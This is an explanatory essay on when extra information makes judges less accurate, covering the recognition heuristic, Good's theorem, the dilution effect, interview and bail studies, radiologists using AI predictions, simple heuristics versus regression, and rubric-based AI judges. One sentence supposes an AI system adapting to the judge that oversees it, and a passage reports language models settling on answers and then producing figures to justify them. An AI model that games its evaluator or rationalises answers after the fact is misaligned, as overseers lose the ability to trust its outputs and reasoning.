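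The result also depends on the order in which people learn names. An order unrelated to size can produce a less-is-more effect by chance, which happened 15–20% of the time in Smithson's simulations with 20 objects and a weak further cue. A researcher who finds the effect in a small set of objects should therefore check how often chance alone would have produced it.

### Forgetting, and knowledge without recognition

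The formula assumes perfect memory, but people forget names they have come across. Smithson reports that Konstantinos Katsikopoulos worked out what follows if memory is imperfect. Let A be the accuracy of choosing a city the person has come across over one they haven't, and let B be the accuracy of their knowledge about two cities they have come across. Suppose they remember each such city with probability h and never falsely recognize a new one. The formula then works as before, except that it counts the cities a person has come across and replaces α and β with

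α′ = 1/2 + h(A − 1/2)

β′ = 1/2 + h²(B − 1/2)

If h is 0.9, A is 0.80 and B is 0.82, then α′ is 0.77 and β′ is about 0.76. There is a small less-is-more effect even though the person's knowledge is more accurate than their experience. To use that knowledge they have to remember both cities, which is less likely than remembering one. (If they have forgotten one of two cities they once knew, recognizing the other says nothing about which is larger.)

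Forgetting also makes Pachur's correlations harder to interpret. As people come across more cities, forgotten names make up a larger share of the names they don't recognize. Their measured α can then fall even if A stays the same.

Forgetting can produce the effect when knowledge is good. *Less-is-more effects without the recognition heuristic* (Beaman, Smith and colleagues, 2010) shows that the effect can also occur in people who never use the recognition heuristic. In the paper's model, a person knows only whether each city they recognize is in the larger or the smaller half of 100 cities. If they recognize just one of the two cities being compared, they choose it if it is in the larger half and choose the unfamiliar city otherwise. If they recognize both and both are in the same half, they guess.

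Suppose this person has heard of the 25 largest cities and the 50 smallest, some of which might be famous for a golf course or for being remote, but not of the 25 in between. They get all 625 pairs of one of the 25 largest and an unfamiliar city right, because they choose the city they know to be large. Once they learn the missing names, they know only that both cities in such a pair are in the larger half, so they have to guess, and they get about 312 fewer right. Their accuracy on all 4,950 pairs falls from about 82% to 75%.

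The presence or absence of a less-is-more effect therefore doesn't prove whether people used the recognition heuristic. Beaman and colleagues use the model to show that the effect can arise in this way, and they don't claim that people actually reason like this. If the person's information about each city is right only 70% of the time, the effect shrinks from about 6 points to 3.

### What would be a fair test?

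In their 2011 reply, Gigerenzer and Goldstein say that many unfavorable studies tested the heuristic outside its proper conditions, which include that people judge from memory and know the names from ordinary life. Pohl accepts that listing the conditions makes the theory clearer, but points out that some of Goldstein and Gigerenzer's own experiments don't meet all of them.

One experiment is the researchers' only evidence that the same people can become less accurate as they recognize more names. Over four weeks, they repeatedly tested Germans on the sizes of American cities the participants had never heard of. The names became familiar, and accuracy fell significantly between the first week and the fourth. But this familiarity came from the experiment, so it was unrelated to the cities' sizes. The result shows that artificial familiarity can make recognition a less useful cue, but not that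 people who learn names by reading the news will become less accurate.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein also cite a BBC test that asked listeners in New York and London whether Detroit or Milwaukee has more inhabitants. Detroit is the right answer, and 65% of listeners in New York and 82% in London chose it. This agrees with the theory, but the test used only one pair of cities, and an earlier study had already found that Germans did better than Americans on that pair. The two audiences also follow different news, which according to Smithson makes it hard to attribute a difference in accuracy to the number of cities they recognize.

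Serwe and Frings expected name recognition to fail at predicting the 127 men's singles matches at Wimbledon in 2004. They asked German amateur tennis players, who had heard of only about half the contestants, which names they recognized, and ranked the contestants by how many amateurs recognized them. This ranking predicted 72% of the matches correctly, compared with 69% for the tournament's seedings and 66% and 68% for two official rankings. The lead over the seedings was only about four matches, but other researchers found similar results at Wimbledon in 2005.

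So the pooled recognition of semi-ignorant people can be as informative as expert opinion. But Smithson notes that the study compares one ranking with another, and doesn't test whether an amateur who has heard of fewer players predicts better than one who has heard of more. Smithson would prefer to follow the same people as they learn or forget the names in a fixed set, because fewer other differences could then account for the results.

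### Language models that ignore what they know

The human studies test whether extra knowledge makes a judge's verdicts worse. A researcher can also ask a language model for the relevant facts separately and check whether its choices agree with them. Lehmann and colleagues did this with river lengths, city populations and similar figures, using ten open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters.

The researchers built a simple statistical predictor to find out what drove the models' choices. It took into account which item was more popular and which had a name more closely associated with words like "longest", and it could learn whether the model tended to choose the item mentioned first or second. It had no access to the figures. For the smallest models, this predictor predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did. The order of the items had the largest effect. Qwen3-1.7B was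 almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose.

For the larger models, their own figures were the better predictor of their choices. These models relied on their figures mostly when the figures were accurate or far apart, a pattern the smallest models hardly showed. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate figures than some much bigger models but made worse choices, because their choices often contradicted those figures.

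So a judge can have the knowledge it needs and not use it. The Qwen3 models were 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate when they could reason before answering. But in many of the written traces the researchers inspected, a model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce figures to justify it.

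## Why extra information cannot hurt an ideal judge but can hurt a real one

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should base a judgment on all the evidence we have. Suppose someone is considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others about the race. Both probabilities are correct under the theory of probability that Ayer was criticizing, because each follows logically from its own evidence, so it is unclear why anyone would prefer to bet using the second.

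In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before acting. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof. Frank Ramsey had already written a version of the argument in two unpublished pages, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related one in 1931.

If extra information makes a judge less accurate on average, at least one of the theorem's premises must be false in that judge's case.

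### Good's theorem

Suppose a judge must choose a verdict v, such as accepting or rejecting an answer. Each verdict has a utility, a number for how good its outcome would be. If a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the expected utility is the chance of being right. The judge can decide now or first make an observation, which will have result e with probability P(e). Let U(v | e) be the expected utility of v once the judge knows e.

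A judge who decides now has to choose one verdict to cover every possible result, and can expect

max over v of [ Σ P(e) U(v | e) ]

A judge who looks first can choose a different verdict for each result, and can expect

Σ P(e) [ max over v of U(v | e) ]

Looking at the evidence before choosing a verdict can't lower the expected value of an ideal judge's decision. The judge can still give the verdict it would have chosen without looking, and will switch only if another verdict is better given the evidence. If the same verdict is best whatever the result, looking adds no value.

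Suppose a reviewer is 60% confident that an answer is correct. If she accepts it now, she has a 60% chance of being right. Suppose she can first run a check that is equally likely to raise her confidence to 90% or lower it to 30%. If her confidence rises, she will accept the answer and be right 90% of the time. If it falls, she will reject the answer and be right 70% of the time, so her average is 80%. A weaker check that moved her confidence to 70% or 50% would leave her average at 60%, because she could do no better than accept the answer after either result.

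*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) gives a geometric reason for the result. The best expected utility a judge can get, plotted against the judge's confidence, forms a convex curve, meaning it never rises above a straight line joining two of its points. For the reviewer, the curve is V-shaped, with its lowest point at 50%. Evidence spreads her confidence out around its starting value, and the curve's average height at the spread-out points is at least its height at the start. In the words of *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026), "A Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself". A Bayesian agent is one that revises its beliefs by the rules of probability.

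### Blackwell's ordering

Good compared having an observation with not having it. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell had already worked out when one source of evidence is at least as useful as another for any decision. For this to hold, someone with the first source must be able to imitate the second by discarding information or adding noise, without knowing the truth. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) describes the non-negative value of new information as a simple case of Blackwell's theorem.

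A judge who has an answer and the reasoning behind it can leave the reasoning unread, so the two together are at least as informative as the answer alone. But many sources can't be ranked this way. For example, a judge usually can't reconstruct the source documents from the reasoning, or the reasoning from the documents. Which of the two is more useful may depend on the decision, even for an ideal judge.

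The ordering also explains why the three sisters don't contradict Good. The eldest sister recognizes every name, so her evidence doesn't include the middle sister's clue, which is whether a name is familiar. She can't recover that clue unless she knows which 50 names her sister recognizes. If she had learned those 50 names first and remembered which they were, she could copy her sister's choice in every pair, so an ideal judge in her position would do at least as well as the middle sister.

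### The premises

Good's theorem assumes that evidence takes no time or effort to obtain and use. Reading a long transcript takes a human reviewer time and attention, and if 40 pages of reasoning make her rush through the next ten answers, her overall accuracy may fall.

The guarantee that extra information can't hurt an ideal judge also requires that looking at the evidence doesn't change what the judge is trying to find out. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that the guarantee can also fail in games, where a player's choices may alter how likely the different situations are. An AI system that adapts to its judge could create such a situation.

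The judge has to know how reliable the evidence is. The expectations in the proof are the judge's own, so a judge who wrongly believes that fluent answers are nearly always correct will expect to benefit from reading them. Hosiasson showed that a better-informed bettor really will gain at least as much over many bets if her probabilities match the actual frequencies. In a separate argument without that assumption, Hosiasson showed only that the bettor can expect to gain at least as much.

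Finally, the judge has to revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best verdict. Skyrms adds that it must be certain in advance that it will do both. He imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment reveals. He also imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst option.

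In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's presuppositions to find out why. Even when every premise holds, the guarantee applies only on average, so true evidence can still lead an ideal judge to the wrong verdict on a particular answer.

### How a valid cue can cost ten points

Suppose a judge has to pick the correct one of two answers, each equally likely to be correct. Cue A points to the correct answer 80% of the time and cue B 60% of the time. Their errors are independent, so B is equally likely to be right whether or not A is. The table shows what happens in 100 typical cases.

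| Cue A | Cue B | Cases | Right with A alone | Right with equal weights | Right with correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Right | Wrong | 32 | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 80 | 70 | 80 |

A judge that gives the cues equal weight has to guess in the 44 cases where they disagree, and gets 22 of those right. Following A alone would get 32 right, so using the other cue lowers the judge's accuracy by ten percentage points, even though that cue is better than chance.

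For independent cues, the correct weight for each cue is the logarithm of the odds that it is right. These weights are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for A and log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for B. Since A's weight is more than three times B's, a judge using these weights always follows A and scores 80%.

The ideal judge can still use cue B to decide how confident to be. When the cues agree, A's answer is correct 86% of the time, and when they disagree it is correct 73% of the time. This would matter if the judge could also refer a case to an expert. Suppose a referral is worth 0.75, on a scale where a right verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. With A alone, the judge would never refer a case and would average 0.80. With both cues, it would refer the 44 cases where the cues disagree and average 0.81.

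The ideal judge gains a little accuracy from more weak cues. With four independent cues like B, the ideal judge overrules A only when all four oppose A, and is right 80.5% of the time. A judge that takes a majority vote of all five cues is right 75.2% of the time.

A judge might use equal weights because nobody has told it how reliable the cues are, or it might know their reliability and still combine them badly. Researchers often can't tell from an experiment which of these happened. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Human Decision Experiments* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 35 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find biased behavior. Only six gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision.

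For an overseer, the lost accuracy is equally real in both cases, but the remedy is different. Telling the judge how reliable each cue is should help one that didn't know, though it may do little for one that combines the cues badly. (Someone also has to estimate those reliabilities, which is a problem in itself when there are few past cases to learn from.)

### Irrelevant facts

A judge should give no weight to a cue with no validity. To test whether people do this, psychologists have added useless facts to useful ones. In many experiments, people made less extreme judgments when they saw both than when they saw only the useful facts. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

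The clearest case is a bead experiment that Shanteau published in 1975. One box contained 70% white beads and 30% red ones, and another contained the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each back, and participants estimated the probability that they came from the mostly white box. After two white beads, the average estimate was 69.3%. The next two beads were a white and a red, which together are equally likely to come from either box, but the average fell to 64.0%. After another white and red, it was 60.6%. The correct answer was 84.5% each time, so each uninformative pair made the average estimate less accurate.

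In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley established the effect for judgments about people. According to Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability* (1989), participants in that work drew strong conclusions about a student's grades when they knew only that he studied 3 or 31 hours a week. They made more moderate predictions when they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept.

Tetlock and Boettger repeated the test with 160 undergraduates, ten in each condition. They chose irrelevant facts that at least 80% of a separate group had rated as useless for predicting grades. One was that the student, Robert, played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month. When participants knew only how long Robert studied, their predictions of his grade point average (GPA) differed from the average of 3.0 by 0.575 points. With the irrelevant facts added, the difference fell to 0.315.

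The drop was larger among participants who expected to explain their judgments in a recorded interview. Their predictions went from 0.62 points away from the average to 0.11 points away. Some of them worked hard to find meaning in the useless facts. One decided that Robert must be emotionally unstable, and therefore a poor student, because he had never dated anyone for more than two months. Expecting an interview also made people respond more strongly to additional relevant facts. So requiring reviewers to justify their verdicts may make them use more of the information they see, whether or not it is relevant.

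This experiment measured how extreme the predictions were. It couldn't measure their accuracy because Robert was invented and had no actual grades, and people who knew only his study hours may have been overconfident. The finding is also in doubt because Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, ran a preregistered version of the grade task with 796 participants and didn't find the basic effect.

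This may be partly because the effect depends on which useless facts the experimenter chooses. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that such facts change how well a person seems to fit a category. A detail that makes Robert seem less like a typical hard-working student weakens the prediction, and one that makes him seem more typical can strengthen it.

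*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to ordinary conversation, in which people usually mention things because they are relevant. A participant who gives some weight to Robert's tennis may be trusting the experimenter to mention only what matters. That trust would be sensible in most conversations, but it could mislead a reviewer who assumes everything in a file is there for a good reason.

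### Interviews

*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) measured how accurately students predicted other students' real grades. Seventy-six Carnegie Mellon students each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's GPA for a particular semester. They also knew the student's course schedule and previous GPA. Most of them predicted a second student's GPA from the same kind of background information, without an interview.

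The predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with actual grades when there was an interview and 0.61 when there wasn't. For the interviewed students, using previous GPA as the prediction would have given a correlation of 0.65. The interviewers had each student's previous GPA, and the experimenters had told them it was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university. But nobody had told them how little the interview would help.

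Halfway through some of the interviews, the interviewee secretly began to answer according to the first letters of the last two words in each question. The answer was yes if both letters were in the same half of the alphabet and no otherwise. No interviewer exposed the trick. The interviewers who received these random answers rated the interview as no less informative than the others did, and their predictions were no worse.

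In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them, and the interviews did not make their predictions less accurate. The correlations were 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without. But previous GPA was also a much weaker predictor for these interviewees (0.37), and a poor cue can reduce accuracy more when there is a good cue to displace. Across both experiments, predictions were significantly less accurate with interviews.

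The first experiment had only seven semester grades to predict and the second had eight, so the results depend heavily on a few students. In the first experiment, judges also made the prediction without an interview last, and for a different student, so practice could explain some of the difference. Still, this is a fairly direct test of the same-judge claim.

Dana and colleagues described the methods to another 169 students and asked which would help them predict most accurately. Although the first experiment suggested that having no interview was better, 57% ranked an interview with random answers above no interview. Asking reviewers what they want to see may therefore be a poor way to find out what helps them.

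### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

In the United States, a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial has to predict what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared such decisions with the predictions of an algorithm that had fewer facts, since it wasn't given what the judge saw and heard in court. In one simulation, following the algorithm would have cut crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people.

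The researchers also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. In the 2017 version of the paper, Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a key problem seems to be that judges respond to "noise" as if it were signal. This agrees with the interview results, but the algorithm differed from the judges both in how it weighed information and in what information it had. It may have done better because it weighed the recorded facts better, and a human judge who saw only those facts might do worse than one who had the extra information too.

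The decisions are also hard to score. If a judge jails someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes we can observe.

Suppose judges release 60 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those released commit a crime. An algorithm would also release 60, including 45 the judges released and 15 they jailed. The number of releases has to be the same for a fair comparison, since anyone can reduce crime by jailing more people. Five of the 45 committed a crime, but there is no record of what the other 15 would have done if released. The algorithm's total could be anything from 5 to 20, so it might be much better than the judges or much worse.

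Researchers can narrow the range by assuming that the jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. That assumption is least safe when the judges jailed someone for a good reason that the records don't contain. The judges may also care about things other than the outcome the algorithm predicts, so a decision that looks like an error may reflect a different goal.

A company that reviews AI-written code has a similar problem. It will eventually hear about many of the bugs in code its reviewers accepted, but it won't learn whether the code they rejected would have worked. If more material only makes the reviewers stricter, fewer bugs will still get through.

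### Radiologists with AI predictions or patient histories

Radiology has missing outcomes too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, note that most chest diseases have no definitive test, and that whether a patient gets an available test depends on what the radiologist recommended. So they had five experienced chest radiologists assess every case and used their combined opinion as the standard. Accuracy in their experiment therefore means agreement with that panel, which could itself be wrong.

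In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI system's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. The AI system gave a probability for each possible disease, based on the image. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray.

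Seeing the patient's history made the radiologists more accurate. Seeing the AI predictions didn't on average, even though the AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists' own probabilities moved toward the predictions, so they hadn't ignored them. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI system was confident or the radiologist was unsure, but made them worse when the AI system was unsure or the radiologist was confident.

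Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. One is that the radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight. This can waste good information but can't do harm by itself. A radiologist who moves only part of the way from her original probability to the correct one will change her diagnosis only if moving all the way would have changed it too.

The radiologists' other error, which can do harm, was to treat the AI prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, and a shadow on the image is four times as likely in those who have it. The odds of disease are 1 to 9 before a radiologist sees the shadow and 4 to 9 afterwards, which is a probability of 31%. If the AI system reports the same shadow, she learns nothing new. But if she counts the report as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds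 by four again and gets 16 to 9, or 64%, so she would diagnose a disease that the patient probably doesn't have.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the radiologists may have updated correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI predictions relate to the disease and to their own reading. In that case, training might help. They calculate that if radiologists combined the information correctly, many more patients would be best served by a radiologist with AI assistance. With radiologists as they are, most cases are better left to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

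The clinical history may have helped partly because it contained facts that weren't in the image, so radiologists were less likely to count the same evidence twice. They also normally have a patient's history when they read an X-ray, and may have learned from practice how much weight to give it.

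## Ignoring cues when their weights must be learned from few cases

In the two-cue example, the ideal judge already knew that one cue was right 80% of the time and the other 60%. A real judge has to estimate such figures from cases whose right answer somebody has checked, and when there are few of them the estimates can be badly wrong. Some psychologists argue that such a judge should ignore part of what the cases seem to show, such as the differences in weight between cues, or even all the cues but one. (Having few checked cases is never an advantage in itself. The argument is about how to use them.)

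### Take-the-best and tallying

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) gives a worked example with five comparisons and three cues. The table below recasts it as five pairs of AI answers, with one correct answer in each pair. Each entry shows which answer a cue favors, with a dash if it favors neither.

| Pair | Cites a source | Shows its working | Is longer | Correct answer |
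|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | – | B |
| 2 | A | B | A | B |
| 3 | – | B | – | A |
| 4 | A | A | A | A |
| 5 | A | A | B | A |
| Validity | 3/4 | 4/5 | 1/3 | |

The longer answer was correct in only one of three pairs, so the judge reverses the cue and counts being shorter in an answer's favor, with a validity of 2/3.

Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed in 1996, has three steps:

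1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that separates the two answers.
3. Choose the answer which that cue favors, and ignore all the remaining cues.

Tallying counts the cues in favor of each answer and chooses the one with more.

Suppose that in a new pair, only answer A shows its working, but only B cites a source, and B is shorter. Take-the-best checks the working first, chooses A and stops. Tallying chooses B by two cues to one. If both answers had shown their working, take-the-best would have moved on to the source and also chosen B.

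Tallying requires learning only whether each cue counts for or against an answer. Take-the-best also requires learning the order of the cues. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method that both rules are usually compared with, estimates a separate weight for every cue and allows for overlap between them. For example, if the answers that show their working are mostly the ones that cite sources, regression adjusts for the partial overlap between those two cues, which take-the-best and tallying ignore.

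Five pairs are too few to learn even the order and direction of the cues reliably. One more pair in which the source was right and the working wrong would put the source first, with a validity of 0.80 against 0.67 for the working. If one of the two pairs in which the longer answer was wrong had turned out the other way, the judge would have counted length in an answer's favor.

### Bias, variance and noise

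Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain the success of simple rules with a standard result from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

When many judges use the same method but learn from different samples of cases, bias is the difference between their average estimate and the truth, and variance measures how widely their estimates scatter around that average. Noise is the unpredictability that would remain even if a judge knew everything about the cues.

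Suppose a cue's true validity is 0.75. One judge estimates it from 10 checked cases. The estimate is unbiased, but its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.0188. A second judge ignores the cases and assumes that every cue has a validity of 0.70. That assumption has no variance, but it is off by 0.05, a squared bias of 0.0025. With 10 cases, the second judge has the smaller expected squared error. The two methods have equal error at 75 cases, and beyond that the estimate is more accurate.

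Errors in cue weights matter only when they change a verdict, but with few cases they often do. If two cues have true validities of 0.75 and 0.65, a judge with 20 usable cases for each will rank them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. With 200 usable cases for each, that falls to between 1% and 2%. If a cue separates only 30% of pairs, the judge needs about 67 checked pairs to get 20 usable cases.

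The same thing happens with curves. Gigerenzer and Brighton made up a yearly temperature pattern that followed a cubic equation, drew samples of 30 noisy readings from it and fitted curves of increasing complexity. Quadratic curves predicted the true pattern better than tenth-degree curves did, even though a tenth-degree curve can reproduce a cubic pattern exactly and a quadratic can't. The more flexible curves had fitted the noise in each sample, which statisticians call overfitting.

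### How the simple rules performed

The main evidence comes from 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, dropout rates in Chicago high schools and how long mammals sleep. In each, the task was to say which of two objects had the higher value. The researchers trained each method on part of the data and tested it on the rest.

Regression fitted the data used for learning better than tallying did, but tallying was more accurate on average on new cases. Take-the-best was the most accurate of the three on new cases, and it looked up an average of only 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two methods used 7.7. When Gigerenzer and Brighton's group asked audiences to guess the result beforehand, experienced decision theorists consistently predicted that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

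Other researchers compared take-the-best with a neural network and several other complex methods on the German city populations. Take-the-best was at least as accurate as the others when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, and less accurate when they learned from more. But the test included the cities the methods had learned from, which favors methods that overfit. Brighton repeated the comparison, testing only on cities the methods hadn't learned from, and take-the-best was the most accurate at every sample size.

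That isn't true of all data. Parpart and colleagues reanalyzed the house prices, which cover 22 houses (231 pairs) and ten cues. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after learning from 20 pairs, but worse after learning from 100. With 10 or 20 pairs to learn from, take-the-best beat regression in 18 of the 20 data sets, and tallying did in 11.

These comparisons somewhat favor the simple rules. Ordinary regression is a weak benchmark when it has to estimate ten weights from 20 cases. The original researchers had also reduced measurements such as living space to "high" or "low" before the comparison, so the complex methods never had the full information.

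### Which cues favor which rule

Even a judge that knows every cue's validity may do well with one rule and badly with the other. The table shows the expected accuracy with three cues that always favor one of the two answers and make independent errors.

| Validities of the three cues | Take-the-best | Tallying | Ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 | 90.0% | 83.4% | 90.0% |
| 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 | 80.0% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
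| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 70.0% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

Take-the-best is ideal for independent cues when the log odds of each cue exceed the sum of the log odds of all less valid cues. With validities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, the log odds are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41, so the two weaker cues together can't outweigh the best one. With validities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65, the two weaker cues have combined log odds of 1.47, against 1.39 for the best cue, so an ideal judge overrules the best cue when both of the others point the other way.

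Take-the-best also does well when cues are highly correlated, because the cues it ignores mostly repeat information from the cues it has already checked. Early work that Gigerenzer and Brighton cite found that tallying did well when the cues together predicted the outcome moderately well at best, the cues were correlated, and there were no more than ten cases per cue.

A rule that suits the cues can still predict worse than another rule once it has to be learned. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a variant that recalculated each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues had left undecided. In one artificial environment, the cues were uncorrelated and weaker cues combined couldn't outweigh a stronger one. Take-the-best had no bias there, but the variant still predicted better. In another, all the cues tracked the outcome as closely as possible but differed in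 how many pairs they separated, and take-the-best predicted better. Variance explained nearly all of the difference in both environments.

There is also a mathematical argument for relying heavily on a single cue without knowing any of the validities. Suppose a judge adds up weighted cues and must fix the weights in advance. One measure of how bad the weights are is risk, the expected squared distance between them and the best possible weights. A minimax strategy chooses the weights that minimize the largest possible risk.

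Suppose one central cue has correlation r with each of p other cues, which have correlation r′ with each other. If r is greater than r′, the minimax weights give the central cue more weight than any other. With five other cues, r = 0.6 and r′ = 0.25, the central cue gets about 1.55 times the weight of each of the others. If the other cues are uncorrelated with each other, this ratio is the square root of p, so with 100 other cues the central cue gets ten times the weight of each. The central cue contains a little information about all the others, so giving it more weight hedges against not knowing which of them matter.

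Recognition of German cities roughly fits this pattern. In pilot data from Goldstein's dissertation research, recognition correlated 0.29 on average with nine facts about the cities, while the facts correlated 0.11 on average with each other.

This argument is about the worst case, which may be far from the typical one. It also supports overweighting the central cue, not discarding the others. When the other cues are uncorrelated with each other, using only the central cue has the same maximum risk as using only the others with equal weights. When they are somewhat correlated, using the others with equal weights can be safer than using the central cue alone.

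### Discarding or down-weighting

Parpart and colleagues accept that simple rules can beat regression but reject the conclusion that the rules are accurate because they ignore information. They argue that regression does badly with few cases because it fits the weights too closely to them. Their remedy is to combine the cases with a prior, a belief about the weights held before seeing any data.

Their argument builds on ridge regression, which looks for weights that fit the past cases but adds a penalty for large ones. It minimizes

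(sum of squared errors) + θ × (sum of squared weights)

where a larger θ corresponds to a stronger prior that the weights are near zero. For a single cue that was right R times and wrong W times, this gives a weight of

(R − W) / (R + W + θ)

Suppose one cue was right in 4 cases out of 4 and another in 30 out of 40. Take-the-best would put the 4-out-of-4 cue first. With θ = 0, that cue has a weight of 1.00 and the other has 0.50. With θ = 10, the weights are 0.29 and 0.40, so the better-tested cue counts for more. The judge still uses the 4-out-of-4 cue but gives it less weight because it was tested on so few cases.

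Parpart and colleagues then assume that the judge knows which way every cue points, so no weight can be negative. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink toward zero and the ratios between them approach 1. Only relative weights matter in a choice between two answers, so with an infinitely strong prior the judge is tallying. With an extremely weak prior, it is doing regression without negative weights.

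The derivation of take-the-best uses a prior that the cues don't overlap. When this prior is infinitely strong, the judge ignores all correlations between cues and uses only each cue's validity. If it then follows the most valid cue that separates the two answers, it makes the same choices as take-the-best. But the same prior gives tallying if the judge takes a majority vote instead. The prior therefore explains why take-the-best ignores overlap, but the rule of following one cue has to be added separately.

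They tested the full range of priors on the 20 data sets, with 10, 20 and 115 pairs to learn from and 1,000 random splits of each. Priors of intermediate strength did best in every data set. They conclude that "it is never optimal to discard information".

When the methods were told the direction of each cue, regression beat tallying at every sample size. Much of tallying's advantage in the earlier comparisons therefore seems to have come from regression getting the direction of some cues wrong. A team that knows from experience that a failed test counts against a piece of code can tell the judge so, and that may help more than a clever choice of rule.

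An intermediate prior helps for the cue with a true validity of 0.75. With 75 checked cases, the estimate and the fixed assumption of 0.70 each have an expected squared error of 0.0025. Their average has half that error, about 0.0013.

But the mixture has to suit the amount of data. With 10 cases, the best mixture gives the data a weight of only 12% and has an error of 0.0022, only slightly below the 0.0025 from ignoring the data. An equal mixture has an error of 0.0053, about twice that of ignoring the data. Finding the best mixture requires knowing how wrong the assumption is, which the judge doesn't know. Parpart and colleagues found that the best strength varied between data sets but stayed roughly the same within each one as the sample grew, so experience with similar tasks could help a judge choose it.

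Defenders of simple rules can reply that people may be unable to down-weight information correctly. Parpart and colleagues suggest that intermediate priors might take too much computation for a brain, which would then use heuristics as approximations that need less. This is a good reason to use heuristics, but defenders who rely on it give up Gigerenzer and Brighton's stronger claim that "minds would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies", even if those strategies took no time or effort.

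The argument that an overseer should ignore some cues is most convincing when the overseer is a person. The students who interviewed each other knew that previous grades were the best statistical predictor, but still predicted less accurately after an interview. Someone who can't give an impression a small weight may do better without it. A computer program that adds up separate scores can give any of them a small weight, such as 0.1.

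*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) offers another defense of ignoring cues, in which the best number of cues is limited even if computation carries no penalty. The theory assumes a judge that is unsure how reliable its evidence is in general. The judge learns something about the answer from each new cue, but the cue also changes its beliefs about that reliability, and the theory counts this change as a penalty. If the judge is unsure enough, the penalty for another cue exceeds the benefit after a finite number of cues, and the judge should stop.

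The result depends on that cost. Bogdan acknowledges that the result would disappear if the judge simply maximized expected utility, so it doesn't conflict with Good's theorem or show that a judge scored on its verdicts should stop early. Bogdan also proves that the theory makes the same choices as take-the-best exactly when each cue's log odds exceed the sum of the log odds of the cues below it. But under that condition, an ideal judge using all the independent cues would make the same choices.

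Bogdan asked seven language models 31 questions that had no determinable answer and 14 control questions that did, and varied how much reasoning the instructions called for. When the models answered directly, they correctly replied 77% of the time that the answer to the first kind of question couldn't be determined. When told to reason first, they did so 62–67% of the time. Their accuracy on the control questions hardly changed. The two weakest models didn't show this decline, and one of them improved.

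The experiment varied the length of reasoning but not the number of cues, and no model had to learn weights from a few cases. All the uncertain questions had the same correct reply, so the models may also have just become more willing to commit to an answer.

### A judge with few verified examples

Developers often give an AI judge a list of criteria, called a rubric, and average its scores on them. This resembles tallying, except that the scores can express degrees of confidence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods with Mistral-7B as the judge. Averaging the graded scores ranked 75% of groups of answers entirely correctly on one data set. Reducing each score to a yes or no cut this to 31%, largely because simple counts produce many ties, which the test treated as failures.

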